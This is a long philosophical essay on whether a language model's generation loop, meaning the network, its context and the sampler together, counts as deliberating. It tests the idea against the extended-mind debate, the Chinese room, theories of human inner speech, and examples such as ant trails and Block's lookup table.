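Planted errors are a special case because the model didn't write them. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had added to his notebook, and they leave the question open. If he noticed the unfamiliar handwriting and ignored the entry, the rest of the notebook could still count as part of his memory.

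The condition about past endorsement separates the trace from the prompt, because the loop produced the trace and a user wrote the prompt. The trace fits the condition imperfectly, since a random sampler sometimes picks a token to which the network gave a probability of 1%, and "endorsed" is a strange word for such a token. No one needs to claim that the network consciously endorsed anything. Clark and Chalmers doubted that the condition is necessary, so it would be unreasonable to insist on it for a language model.

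### Output that comes back as input

A notebook mostly stores things for later. Clark's later work pays more attention to activities that drive thinking while it is going on. *Supersizing the mind* (2008) describes an experiment by Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues in which children memorised a list, solved mathematical problems and then tried to recall the list. Children told not to gesture during the problems recalled less. Remembering not to gesture might itself have been a burden, but participants who happened not to gesture also recalled less. According to Goldin-Meadow, this is because gesturing takes over some of the load of the mathematics. Clark goes further and counts the gestures as part of the thinking.

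Clark sees no principled reason to draw the mind's boundary at the skin, and he thinks writing often works in the same way. He cites a conversation between the physicist Richard Feynman and the historian Charles Weiner. When Weiner described Feynman's notes as a record of his work, Feynman objected that he had done the work itself on the paper.

The general idea is that a cognitive process can create outputs, such as speech, gestures or written words, that return as inputs and drive it along. Clark compares this to a turbocharged engine, whose exhaust helps force more air into the engine. The exhaust is both an output and an input, and Clark thinks the whole cycle clearly belongs to the mechanism that produces the car's power.

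The generation loop fits this description better than gesturing does. A child who is kept from gesturing can still think, though perhaps less well. If the loop didn't return the network's tokens to it, the network would receive the same input on every pass and give the same probabilities, so there would be no hundred-step process to explain.

Wheeler accepts that an input can be part of a mechanism but denies that it becomes part just because it is a recycled output. In his reading, Clark shows at most that the line between the embedded and extended views becomes unclear when output returns as input. If so, we could choose either description by temperament, and the extended view would have no advantage. An everyday example supports Wheeler's caution. A singer on stage hears her own voice through a loudspeaker and adjusts her pitch, so her output returns as input and drives her singing, but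 the loudspeaker doesn't sing. The case for counting the trace as part of what deliberates therefore has to rest on what the returning text contributes, namely the options and results that later steps work on.

### Digital Andy

Clark has since considered whether an AI system can be extended in this sense. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) presents Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

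The researchers split 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words in total, into 7,931 paragraphs and, in a second version, into 1,086 longer sections. An OpenAI model converted each passage into a vector of 1,536 numbers, placing passages with similar meanings close together. When a user asks a question, an app converts it the same way, finds the 20 nearest paragraphs or the five nearest sections, and puts them into a prompt with the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another OpenAI model, then answers in the character of Clark.

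Digital Andy relies on a store outside the network, without any change to the network's weights, much as Otto relies on a notebook for the museum's address. Smart and colleagues suggest that readers who dislike talk of a model's mind ask instead whether the model's computation extends to the store.

They tried 20 questions with each kind of passage and without retrieval. Without retrieval, and with the default instruction to be a helpful assistant, the model replied that it wasn't familiar with "wideware", one of Clark's terms, and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With retrieval, it answered both correctly. On a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only the version that searched paragraphs succeeded, because the search through longer sections found no passage that mentioned her.

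Surprisingly, when they switched retrieval off but told the model to impersonate Clark, it now gave correct answers about wideware and Otto. It had probably learned about Clark's work in training. This creates the *redundancy problem*. Otto needs his notebook because he can't recall the address, but the network seemed to contain much of the information already.

Smart and colleagues reply with a variation on the original story, in which Inga could remember the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway and acts on what she reads. They see no reason to treat her use of the notebook differently from Otto's. Likewise, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper still did it on paper, even if she could have done it in her head. The notebook would play no part only if Inga read the entry and then ignored it. There is some evidence that the model didn't ignore the retrieved passages. For instance,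 it connected the "Dark Room Problem" with predictive processing, the theory of the brain as a prediction machine, when it had the passages but not when it lacked them. However, the researchers judged the answers informally and used only one answer per question in each condition.

The same reply applies to written reasoning when a network could have reached its answer without it. The redundancy is a problem only if the network had already computed the answer before writing the text.

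The *agency problem* proved harder. When Otto wants to visit the museum, he opens the notebook himself. In Digital Andy, the app, rather than the language model, receives the question, searches the database and writes the prompt. It then sends the prompt to the model and displays the answer. Smart and colleagues consider a version in which a helper called George looks things up for Otto. If George responds to Otto's requests or anticipates his needs, perhaps he belongs to Otto's extended system. But the app calls the model, never the reverse, so one could equally say that the model is part of the app's extended computation.

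Paul Smart and his co-authors conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system. They add in a footnote that they don't all agree about the importance of the agency problem, and that the paper presents the view of Smart, the lead author. They also put both problems to Digital Andy. Its answers favoured extension, but they drew on Clark's own writings and so aren't independent support.

The verdict doesn't apply to every system with retrieval. In "active" retrieval, the system uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how good its answer will be, and runs a search if the estimate is low. Other models use outside tools such as Wolfram's mathematical software, and ChatGPT can search the web without an explicit instruction. Smart and colleagues think such systems avoid the agency problem, but don't claim that they are extended. They leave open whether philosophers should widen the theory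 to include AI or restrict it to living things.

### Who starts the next pass

The agency problem seems even clearer in ordinary text generation. A program outside the network appends the latest token, starts the next pass and hands over the context, so the network doesn't decide to read its trace. When the program stops, the network does nothing. If the case for Digital Andy fails because an app fetched the passages, one could argue that the case for the trace fails for the same reason.

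The outside programs contribute very different things, however. Digital Andy's app selects passages by comparing their meaning with the question, so it has a substantial effect on what the network reads. The program that runs the generation loop just returns everything to the network and runs it again, unless the text has ended or reached its limit. Apart from the sampler's choice among likely tokens, the network's own output determines what gets added. It also largely determines when the loop stops, by giving a high probability to the end marker. The loop program is like a George who always holds the notebook open in front of Otto and writes down whatever Otto dictates, but has little influence on what Otto thinks.

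Clark's earlier work suggests another reply, because it distinguishes what recruits the parts of an extended process from how information flows once they are in place. In people, the brain does most of the recruiting, so human thinking is "organism centered" even when it isn't confined to the organism. But once a person has picked up pencil and paper, Clark thinks the boundary of the skin makes no difference to how the problem gets solved. Engineers assembled the generation loop, but on Clark's distinction, how the loop came to exist doesn't settle which parts contribute to solving a problem when it runs.

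The agency problem also depends on what we count as the subject. Smart and colleagues first use the name "Digital Andy" for the model and the retrieved text together, but when they discuss agency they use it for the model alone. On the first usage, the retrieved text is already part of Digital Andy, so there is nothing to extend. The same choice arises with the loop. The agency problem is a good objection to the claim that the network is a thinker that uses its text as Otto uses his notebook, but the case for the loop doesn't require such a thinker. If a single pass can't deliberate about hard problems, then nothing deliberated about them until the network, context and sampler ran together, so there was no earlier deliberator to extend.

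This answer weakens the comparison with Otto. Clark and Chalmers begin with Otto, who has desires and makes decisions whether or not his notebook is part of his mind, and they ask how far he extends. Without a subject like him, the word "extended" is misleading, and Otto's case only partly supports the claim about the loop. It still supports the idea that location doesn't determine what belongs to a process. But defenders of the claim must show separately that the running loop is the kind of thing that can deliberate, which nobody has to show for Otto.

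### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended view of a fallacy, which is to infer that an object is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with her, or is "coupled" to her. They mock the inference with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. As Wheeler explains their point, even if thinking causally depends on something, that thing need not be part of the thinking. People can't think without oxygen, for example, but oxygen is not part of their thinking.

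Adams and Aizawa point out in *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* that many kinds of functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its role and not its material, imply that extended cognition is possible. They don't claim that it is impossible, but they disagree with Clark about whether real cases of people with notebooks qualify.

Clark answers the riddle by saying that nobody thinks the pencil does arithmetic. A single neuron doesn't do arithmetic either, but it can be part of something that does. Clark likewise says that a sequence of gestures alone could never be a cognitive process, and that gestures have a cognitive role only together with the right neural activity. Menary (2010) collected chapters on this dispute in *The Extended Mind*, including one in which Don Ross and James Ladyman question whether the supposed fallacy is a fallacy by the standards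 of mature sciences.

A defender of the loop can avoid the fallacy by starting from the definition of deliberation. Keeping options available is one of its four requirements, so if the context keeps them available, it does part of what deliberation consists of, while the data centre's power supply does not. This is a better argument than coupling, but it has a gap. Cooking a meal also requires keeping the ingredients available, and a refrigerator that does so isn't cooking. The defender can reply that the ingredients exist before the cook starts, whereas the loop creates the option "10 + 13, then 23 + 9 − 4" by writing it, and later steps change its status from promising to rejected. So the context is more like the pan than the refrigerator, though it isn't obvious whether a pan is part of the cooking.

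Adams and Aizawa also require genuine cognition to involve *underived content*. The word "museum" in Otto's notebook derives its meaning from how English speakers use it. They hold that thoughts in a brain have meaning without any such convention. Clark has replied that a person can think with imagined diagrams whose meaning is conventional, such as overlapping circles that stand for sets. He has also replied that a cognitive process might need underived content somewhere but not in every part.

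This demand doesn't clearly favour the network over the loop. The network's vectors got their roles from training on human text, so a critic who counts all of that content as derived should conclude that nothing in a language model thinks. If a more lenient critic says that a vector stands for spiders because of how the network uses it, then tokens can have content on the same grounds. If training produced a model that wrote "green" whenever an approach had failed, and then always returned to the starting numbers, "green" would function as "go back" in that loop, whatever the word means in English.

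### The embedded alternative

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers the embedded view as a competing explanation of the same facts. On this view, thinking depends very heavily on things outside the organism, often in unexpected ways, but doesn't include them. Rupert's example is a man in a room with his best friend, the only other thing there that moves. He can find her with a quick look for signs of life, without a detailed mental picture of the room and everything in it. His surroundings make the task easier, and we can explain this without counting the room as part of his mind.

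Rupert's main argument is that if the extended view explains no more than the embedded view, we should keep the embedded view, because it requires a smaller change to existing theory. He also denies that something is part of thinking just because we can't understand the thinking without it. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

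On an embedded account of a language model, the network does a little thinking in each pass and uses the text as a tool. Editing the text changes the answer because changing a tool changes its results, and written steps help because they reduce what the network has to hold internally. This account is consistent with everything the experiments on traces have found.

Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity. They argue that we take "one step too many" if we explain Otto's walk by saying that he believed the museum was at whatever address his notebook contained, and that this address was 53rd Street. In the puzzle, the short explanation is that the model switched to 13 − 9 because 10 + 13 had failed. The embedded version is that the network read a text according to which 10 + 13 had failed. Clark (2007), in *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, adds that the conservative view risks obscuring much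 of what is valuable in such cases. The embedded version seems to add a step without adding information, though this is a minor drawback if the step is true.

Rupert's argument from economy is weaker for language models than for people. It favours whichever theory is already established, and psychology has long treated the individual organism as its subject. No comparable tradition treats the network alone as the subject, since people have always used "the model" for both the network and the loop. The embedded view also suits thinkers who can continue without their external aids. Otto still wants to see the exhibition when he doesn't have his notebook, but a network that loses the context and cache keeps no trace of the task.

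A supporter of the embedded view might compare the passes to a game of chess by post, in which the players do all their thinking at their desks and the letters only carry the moves. That fairly describes ordinary postal chess, because each player remembers a plan between letters. But if both players forgot everything after each move and had to write their plans, doubts and rejected ideas in the letters, it would be much less natural to say that the letters only carried the moves.

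### Evidence that could separate the two views

Both views predict that editing a trace may change the answer, so a better test would compare how a network treats its own text with how it treats the same text from someone else. Clark and Chalmers hold that when Otto reads his notebook, information moves within one system rather than entering from outside. Researchers could place an identical half-finished trace either in the model's own turn or in a user's message. If the network continued directly from its own trace but checked the user's version line by line, the trace would be functioning more like memory. If it assessed both as documents, that would favour the embedded view. Macar and colleagues found that resampled sentences had more effect than sentences the researchers wrote, which is slight evidence for the first result, but the two kinds of sentence also differed in wording.

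Another test would examine a model just before it picks between two plans it has written out. Suppose researchers found both plans fully represented in the network's vectors at that point, and blocking attention to the earlier text no longer affected the choice. The network would then have loaded the options from the text and compared them internally. If the network instead kept retrieving details of each plan from the text, the comparison would be spread across the network and the text.

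Differences in how memory behaves might also help. Wheeler mentions Adams and Aizawa's argument that human memory favours the first and last items on a list, while an external store need not. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that several language models similarly used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input. But this probably reflects how the network reads the text rather than how the text stores information, and a person skimming a notebook might show the same pattern. Wheeler thinks such differences matter only if our account of cognition makes them matter. Experiments can establish where the building, keeping and comparing happen, but we still have to decide whether doing one of these jobs is enough to make something part of what deliberates.

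### The Chinese room

An older thought experiment tests whether location should matter to that decision. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

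According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. The claim that the loop deliberates has the same form. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and characters and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

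Searle's answer assumes that moving the rule book and paper into the man's head makes no difference to whether anything understands. This assumption is close to the parity principle, although Searle uses it to reach the opposite conclusion. If the assumption is right, whether the context is inside or outside the network can't matter to deliberation. Suppose someone calls the text a mere tool when it sits in separate computer memory, but would count it as part of the thinking if engineers built the same store into the network. That person needs to name some other difference between the two cases.

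A well-known weakness of this answer is that the man may fail to understand Chinese while a system he runs in his head does understand it. Suppose he memorised the weights of a language model and worked through every pass for 4, 9, 10 and 13 as pure arithmetic, without knowing what the tokens meant. He would not know that anyone was trying to make 24. The failed opening would be in his memory, but he would not have considered it. If anything deliberated about the puzzle, it would be the loop he was running. So being inside someone's head isn't enough to make a thing part of that person's thinking.

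Searle would say that nothing deliberated, because manipulating symbols by their shape doesn't give them meaning. That is an objection to premise 1, since the four requirements don't include understanding, and it applies equally to a network that keeps all its text inside.

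## The comparison with human inner speech

Someone who sets aside Searle's worry about meaning may still doubt premise 1. In the generation loop, a pass only produces probabilities and the sampler only picks a token. If neither step is deliberation, it seems odd that repeating them a thousand times would be. People, by contrast, seem to be deliberating at every moment while they deliberate. But an old argument suggests that they can't be, and several theories of human thought already describe careful thinking as a loop.

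### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle set out the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack the idea that acting intelligently always means thinking about what to do and then doing it. People can also do this thinking well or badly, as when a chess player wastes five minutes on a harmless threat. If intelligent action always needed prior thinking, then thinking intelligently would need earlier thinking about how to think, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin.

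Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder applied this to deliberation in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012). Deliberating is voluntary, and people do it for reasons, as when someone lists the costs of a new job because the costs matter. If doing something for a reason always required deliberating about it, listing the costs would require another deliberation about whether to list them, and the voluntary steps of that deliberation would require still more. They argue that similar problems arise even if the other deliberation only has to be possible. They conclude that we can think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary, and that these processes generate the steps of ordinary deliberation.

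This shows only that deliberation does not come before every step, while the doubt about the loop is that no step is itself a deliberation. A similar argument applies to that doubt. If every step of a deliberation had to be a smaller deliberation, each of those would also have to be made of deliberations, and so on without end. Half a minute of brain activity can't be divided like that forever, so at some level human deliberation must consist of steps that are not deliberations.

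Many philosophers think Ryle's regress fails against its best-known target, the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person can use her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without stopping to think about it. Ginet's reply doesn't help a critic of the loop, because it depends on people using what they know without deliberating.

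However, the regress doesn't show that a network's passes are the right kind of steps. Arpaly and Schroeder's basic processes respond to reasons. A critic could say that a person thinks of the cost because it counts against the job, while a network writes "cost" because that word is likely to come next. Both explanations can be true of a network, since training may have made the word likely because costs count against jobs. Whether a particular model responds to the reason or only to the wording is an empirical question.

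### Dennett's serial machine

Daniel Dennett's theory is mainly about consciousness, but it also describes how a brain could come to think in steps. In *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology* (1986), Dennett discussed the psychologist Julian Jaynes's view that consciousness appeared in historical times, after people acquired certain concepts. Dennett was happy to drop Jaynes's claims about brain structure and treat the theory as one about software. On this version, the brain's hardware may be the same as it was thousands of years ago, but it now runs a new virtual machine, a machine that exists as a program on another machine. He compared this to the programming language LISP, which makes things possible that nobody could discover by examining a computer's hardware.

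In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett described the virtual machine as serial, running on a brain whose many specialised processes work in parallel. People acquire it largely by talking to themselves. He imagined an early human who asks for help when nobody is nearby and finds herself answering. One part of her brain had information that another part needed, but the two had no useful internal connection. Hearing herself ask the question brought it to the part that had the information. Later, people learned to do this silently.

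In Dennett's loop, the specialised processes of a brain receive words that the same brain produced. None of these processes is the deliberator, because Dennett denies that the brain has a central place where an inner self looks at everything and decides. The deliberator has to be the whole person.

### Carruthers's cycles of fast thinking

Psychologists often divide reasoning into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and reflective. In *An Architecture for Dual Reasoning* (2009), Peter Carruthers argued that System 2 consists of repeated cycles of System 1 rather than being a separate reasoner. In each cycle, a person mentally rehearses an action, often saying a sentence, and the brain makes the resulting image available to its fast systems for memory, inference and evaluation. Their output then leads to the next rehearsal.

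Carruthers gives an example in a blog post, *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*. Jane is doing the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and she must turn over only those needed to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Like most people, she first thinks of turning over just the A. But she is reflective, so she pauses. Memories become active and compete for her attention, and she tells herself that she once took a logic course, then asks herself what it taught. The question starts a new search of her memory, which brings up a rule from the course about looking for a case where the first part of a conditional is true and the second is false. She now sees that she needs to turn over the A and the 7.

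Jane's inner sentences matter because they give her fast systems new input. Under the working definition, however, her thinking is a borderline case of deliberation. She has two candidate answers and a standard for judging them, but most of the selection happens when memories compete for attention, which seems similar to how fighting and fleeing compete in the animal. Careful human reasoning may therefore involve less deliberation than it seems to.

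When Jane decides to pause, something has to manage her reasoning, so the regress might seem to return. Fletcher and Carruthers argue in *Metacognition and reasoning* (2012) that people manage their reasoning with a patchwork of strategies they learn individually and from their culture. If they are right, we can't dismiss "This start is not working, so go back" in a model's trace merely because the model learned such moves from human writing and training rewards.

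In Carruthers's theory, Jane reasons through repeated cycles in which her fast systems receive the actions she rehearses. But he denies that her inner sentences are judgments or decisions. "I'll turn over the 7" leads to action only if other processes act on it, such as a standing desire to do what she has said she will do. A critic of premise 4 could likewise argue that "go back to 4, 9, 10, 13" is not a decision, only a sentence that prompts one in later passes. That seems plausible for a single sentence, but the sentence could still be part of a deliberation, because not every part of a deliberation has to be a decision.

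### Frankish's second level

In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), Frankish proposes that the mind has two levels, in contrast to "single-strand" theories, which treat all reasoning as the same kind of thing. The basic mind works automatically. People create the second level, the supermind, by using language deliberately and committing themselves to treat certain claims as premises. In *Systems and Levels* (2009), he connected these levels to the two systems of reasoning. Processes inside the person do the fast reasoning, while the person does the slow reasoning intentionally.

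The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes one of his later examples. Someone wondering whether to go to a party with colleagues asks himself, "What will it be like?" Automatic processes recall earlier parties and predict that an annoying colleague will be there. The person then says to himself, "Henry will probably be there", which prompts an automatic estimate of the effort of putting up with Henry. Finally, he says that he can't face it and won't go. In this loop, the person deliberates by saying sentences to himself, and automatic processes take those sentences as input and resolve the smaller questions.

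Frankish considers the inner sentences part of the thinking because they are critical to the decision. Someone doing mental arithmetic may repeat "six" to remember a digit. On Wade Munroe's account, only the sound stays in working memory, so she has to interpret it again when she needs the number. Munroe argues that the inner speech is then essential to the reasoning but, unlike Frankish, he doesn't infer that it is part of it. Premise 4 faces the same gap between being essential to reasoning and being part of it, and the gap evidently remains even when the words are in someone's head.

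Frankish also disagrees with Carruthers about decisions. For Frankish, telling oneself "I will go to the gym today" can be a commitment, which creates an obligation to go. He has argued that such second-level attitudes are virtual and partly realised in attitudes of the basic mind. This makes his theory the hardest of the three to apply to a language model. A model's plan may constrain what it writes later, but it's unclear who would be obliged to follow it. The working definition requires only the constraint, so some philosophers will think it leaves out something important.

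All three theories support the idea that steps which do not deliberate can together amount to deliberation when their outputs return as inputs. They do not directly support attributing the deliberation to the loop, because in each theory a person deliberates, and a person is more than a loop of this kind. A defender of the loop has to argue that it is the closest counterpart to the person in these theories. The network alone is a poor candidate because its role is closer to that of the fast processes.

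### Buckner's proposal

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner suggests that we use a language model as one component of a larger system, where it would do what inner speech does for people. He suggests this in place of evaluating the model as the sole bearer of reasoning or consciousness.

The idea comes from a disagreement between the developmental psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky. Both observed that young children talk to themselves. Piaget thought this was immature communication that children grow out of, while Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later became silent inner speech. Buckner's example is a child learning to tie her shoes. A rhyme about rabbit ears helps her remember the steps, watch the laces and keep the goal in mind. Adults seem to use inner speech in a similar way. When experimenters made adults repeat distracting sentences, they became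 worse at combining geometric and other cues to find their bearings.

Buckner argues that the rhyme helps because the child already has eyes, hands, a memory and a wish to tie her shoes. A "pure" language model, trained only to predict text, has no memories that last from one chat to the next, no consistent goals, no visual imagination and no emotional reactions. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if someone deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the anger remains. He thinks longer contexts and hidden instructions probably only "finesse" these problems. The bare loop of network, text and sampler would therefore not be enough.

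One of Buckner's examples of a better system is Google's Inner Monologue robot. In a simulation, a person asked it to move blocks into bowls of a different colour. One component described the scene in words, a language model wrote a goal and the next action, and another component reported whether the action had worked. Because they all added to the same growing text, this is still a loop through text. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason for the failure, the language model proposed looking for a lighter one. Buckner therefore agrees with defenders of the loop view that the network should not get all the credit, but disagrees about how much else the system needs.

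Another of Buckner's examples, *Tree of Thoughts*, weakens the disagreement. He treats the method as a way of thinking ahead and evaluating plans, but it adds only a search program and ratings of positions to the language model. The system has no senses, feelings or memories of earlier puzzles. If it deliberates about how to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, then most of the faculties Buckner lists aren't necessary for deliberation. Reasoning models can now write such a search into their own context. Buckner limits his description to models like GPT-3 and BERT, and allows that it may not fit later ones.

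He is also mostly asking a bigger question, about what general intelligence and agency require. A system could deliberate for two minutes without having a stable personality. But one of his complaints does apply to deliberation, which is that a model may switch repeatedly between incompatible opinions when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. If a model concludes that one plan is better by comparing it with another, and a user can reverse that conclusion just by insisting, the comparison did little to settle which plan the model favors.

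### Which differences matter

The brain stays active between inner utterances. On Carruthers's account, it may keep searching memory until a solution suddenly comes to mind, which would explain why sleeping on a problem can help. A network does nothing between passes, and its weights stay the same throughout. But the four requirements don't include continued work between steps. Nor do they include lasting learning, and a person with severe amnesia can still compare two dishes on a menu.

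This difference affects how much of the deliberation the words contain. The text and the weights together determine a network's state, including its cache, but a transcript of someone's inner speech doesn't determine most of her brain's state. The man deciding about the party might think only "Henry..." and stay at home, and nobody could reconstruct his reasons from that word. *'What the...!' The role of inner speech in conscious thought* argues that Carruthers's theory has trouble explaining fragments like this. Whatever the right explanation, a person can keep options available without putting them into words.

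Some people apparently think with little inner speech most of the time. Buckner cites research by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan in which people who reported little inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but did not seem much worse at switching between tasks. *Inner Speech* (2015), a review of the psychology, describes mixed evidence on logical reasoning. Occupying people's verbal abilities generally impairs such reasoning no more than occupying their spatial abilities does. So inner speech is probably only one of several ways people deliberate, whereas an ordinary transformer has only its context to connect one pass to the next. That makes the case for counting the words as part of the deliberation stronger for the model than for the person.

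People also seem to hear their inner speech, while a network receives a token as a vector with no sound. But perception isn't one of the requirements, and deaf people can deliberate in sign language, so hearing can't be necessary. A more interesting difference is why the words return. In the theories of Dennett and Carruthers, self-directed speech spreads information among systems that would otherwise work separately. The brain already has plenty of internal loops, so it doesn't need speech just to perform steps in sequence. A transformer sends the token back to the same network, mainly because it has run out of layers. The resemblance to inner speech is real, but an engineer could remove the transformer's need to send tokens back by letting its layers repeat. Dennett's early human would still need to talk to herself even if she had a longer pause.

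Goals and feelings matter more, because comparing options requires a standard. At the party, the man's dislike of Henry supplies one. In the Game of 24, the prompt supplies it, and the number 24 works as a target whether or not anyone cares about reaching it. The goal can also come from someone else. As Buckner notes, people often accept goals from parents and teachers. The standard has to last through the deliberation, but it doesn't have to last into the next conversation.

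A person may also rely on feelings to know when to stop. Munroe suggests that an inner sentence can function as a judgment, ending the inquiry and leading to action, when a "feeling of rightness" accompanies it. A loop also needs a way to stop, or it will go on comparing until it reaches the length limit. A rise in the network's probability of beginning the answer could end the comparison without any feeling, as long as the probability rises because of the comparison and not just because the trace has become long.

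The standard is harder to identify when the prompt doesn't supply one. If a user asks which of two job offers is better and mentions no preferences, the model has to rely on priorities that training built into its weights, or on ones it makes up as it writes. Researchers could test whether the model has a standard of its own, in the sense that the definition needs, by asking the same question in many wordings. If the model kept favouring the same offer for the same reasons, it would have one. If its priorities changed with the wording, it could still write out a comparison, but the wording would largely determine which offer it favoured.

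## The objection that any reactive system with a memory would deliberate

A component that reacts to what it reads, a store it can write to and a standard for comparing what it has written are not much to ask of a deliberator. Ordinary computer programs have all three. Premise 1 invites this complaint because it defines deliberation by what a process does, without mentioning understanding, consciousness or any particular material. As an argument, the complaint goes like this:

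1. The network only reacts to its input. The loop gets to count as deliberating because it adds a store whose contents return as input.
2. Many very simple controllers also have such a store, and some of them can compute anything that any computer can.
3. If a store turns the network into part of a deliberator, it does the same for every one of these controllers.
4. So "the loop deliberates" may be true, but it is uninformative, because it would be equally true of nearly any machine with a memory.

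Step 2 is a mathematical fact. Mathematicians have found universal Turing machines whose control unit, or head, follows a fixed table of fewer than thirty rules. Such a head is about as reactive as a mechanism can be. The universality results for networks with random weights show the same for systems closer to language models.

Step 3 is easier to attack, because someone who thinks the loop deliberates need not claim that having a memory is enough for deliberation. But they then have to explain what else is needed.

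### Sprevak's Martians

Mark Sprevak raised a similar problem for the extended view in *Extended cognition and functionalism* (2009). *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind* (Drayson, 2010) quotes his argument at length and criticises it. The argument starts from functionalism, which defines mental states by their roles. One attraction of this view is that it allows Martians to have beliefs even if their bodies are quite unlike ours. A functionalist therefore has to describe the roles loosely, because including human reaction times, for example, would rule the Martians out. Sprevak imagines a Martian whose memory consists of ink marks inside its head. If those marks can be beliefs, then by the parity principle so can the marks in Otto's notebook.

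So far this helps the extended view. But a Martian's memory might also work like a library, an address book or the internet, and then people who use those would have extended minds too. In Sprevak's most extreme example, his computer contains a program that calculates Mayan calendar dates 5,000 years into the future. He never runs it and doesn't know it is there. A Martian could be born with the same program in its head and never use it either. If the Martian's program is a cognitive process, so is the one on the computer. Sprevak thinks the computer's program is plainly not a cognitive process, and he blames functionalism for implying that it is.

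The four requirements for deliberation are also a loose functional definition, so they are open to the same objection. Clark and Chalmers tried to exclude such cases by pointing to features of Otto's notebook, such as easy access and automatic endorsement. Sprevak replies that some processes inside human heads lack these features. People don't automatically endorse what they imagine, for example, and under the parity principle we can't ask more of a notebook than of a brain. Drayson answers that Clark and Chalmers were describing beliefs like Inga's, not setting conditions for all cognition. The four requirements likewise apply to only one kind of process. But Drayson admits that finding suitable features for every kind of mental state is a lot to ask of defenders of the extended view.

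Drayson reports Wheeler's reply that the original intuition was only that creatures with different bodies could think, not that everything in a Martian's head is thinking. Much of what happens in a human head, for example, only regulates breathing. Drayson adds that we would be more likely to count the Martian's calendar program as cognitive if it were integrated with the rest of the Martian's thinking, but then it would no longer be equivalent to a forgotten file on a computer. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* suggests that human belief may depend on relations to other human states, such as consciousness or deliberate judgment, and that records in a notebook may lack those relations.

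A defender of the loop should be careful about borrowing that last suggestion, because if deliberation depends partly on relations to consciousness, a bare loop of network, context and sampler may not have them. Drayson offers a safer reply, arguing that Sprevak's case, if it works at all, works against extended beliefs and not against extended processes such as rotating a shape on a screen. Deliberation is a process, but this reply helps the defender only partly, because "deliberate" is also an everyday word for something that people do, and Drayson notes that our concept of the mind is tied to agency and the self.

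### Seven cases

A more direct way to test the definition is to apply it to particular systems, including several that hardly anyone would call deliberators.

| System | Builds options for the occasion | Keeps them available | Compares them | Comparison settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair text generator | No | No | No | No |
| Turing machine | Depends on its program | Depends on its program | Depends on its program | Depends on its program |
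| Ants choosing a path | Partly | Yes, until the scent fades | Only by strength of scent | The stronger scent usually wins |
| Lookup table run in a loop | No, it holds them all beforehand | Yes | Doubtful | Only if the table covers altered texts |
| Model writing filler | Not in the text | Not in the text | Not in the text | No |
| Model rationalising a settled answer | Yes, in writing | Yes | Yes, in writing | No |
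| Search for 24 | Yes | Yes | Against the target | Unknown without an intervention |

The word-pair generator is about the simplest language model there is. For every word, it stores how often each other word came next in some collection of text. It picks a next word at random in proportion to those frequencies, appends it and repeats. This is a generation loop with a growing context, except that $f$ ignores every token but the last. The generator might write "go back" by chance, but it never rereads its earlier words, so they can't influence what follows. If it always picks the most frequent continuation, it repeats the same cycle once any word recurs. The generator is a reactive system with a memory, but it can't deliberate about anything, so the objection is too strong as it stands.

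A Turing machine that adds two numbers doesn't deliberate, because addition involves no alternatives. The same head could build, keep and compare plans if its tape held a planning program.

The ants are harder to judge. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way back to the nest, and other ants tend to follow the stronger of two trails. Ants on a shorter route return sooner, so its trail builds up faster and attracts more ants, until most of the colony uses it. No ant has to remember or measure either route, because the scent on the ground serves as the memory. The colony makes the trails for this particular choice, keeps both available and chooses between them in a way that depends on their lengths.

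On Sloman's account, the colony has no description of how the routes differ. The ants follow the stronger trail, much as an animal fights or flees depending on which impulse is stronger. If a shorter path opens late, the colony may stay on the longer one because the old trail is already strong, which suggests that it never compared the routes themselves. Still, someone who thinks that comparing options only means being sensitive to the difference between them will want to say that the ants deliberate, and the definition doesn't specify "compare" precisely enough to exclude them.

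Filler, by contrast, is easy to tell apart from rationalisation here because it contains no options. A rationalisation may contain a full set of options and a careful comparison of them, so only the last requirement excludes it.

### The lookup table

Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by finding the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. Millière and Buckner explain that Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. Such a database could run in the generation loop if it stored one next token for each possible text.

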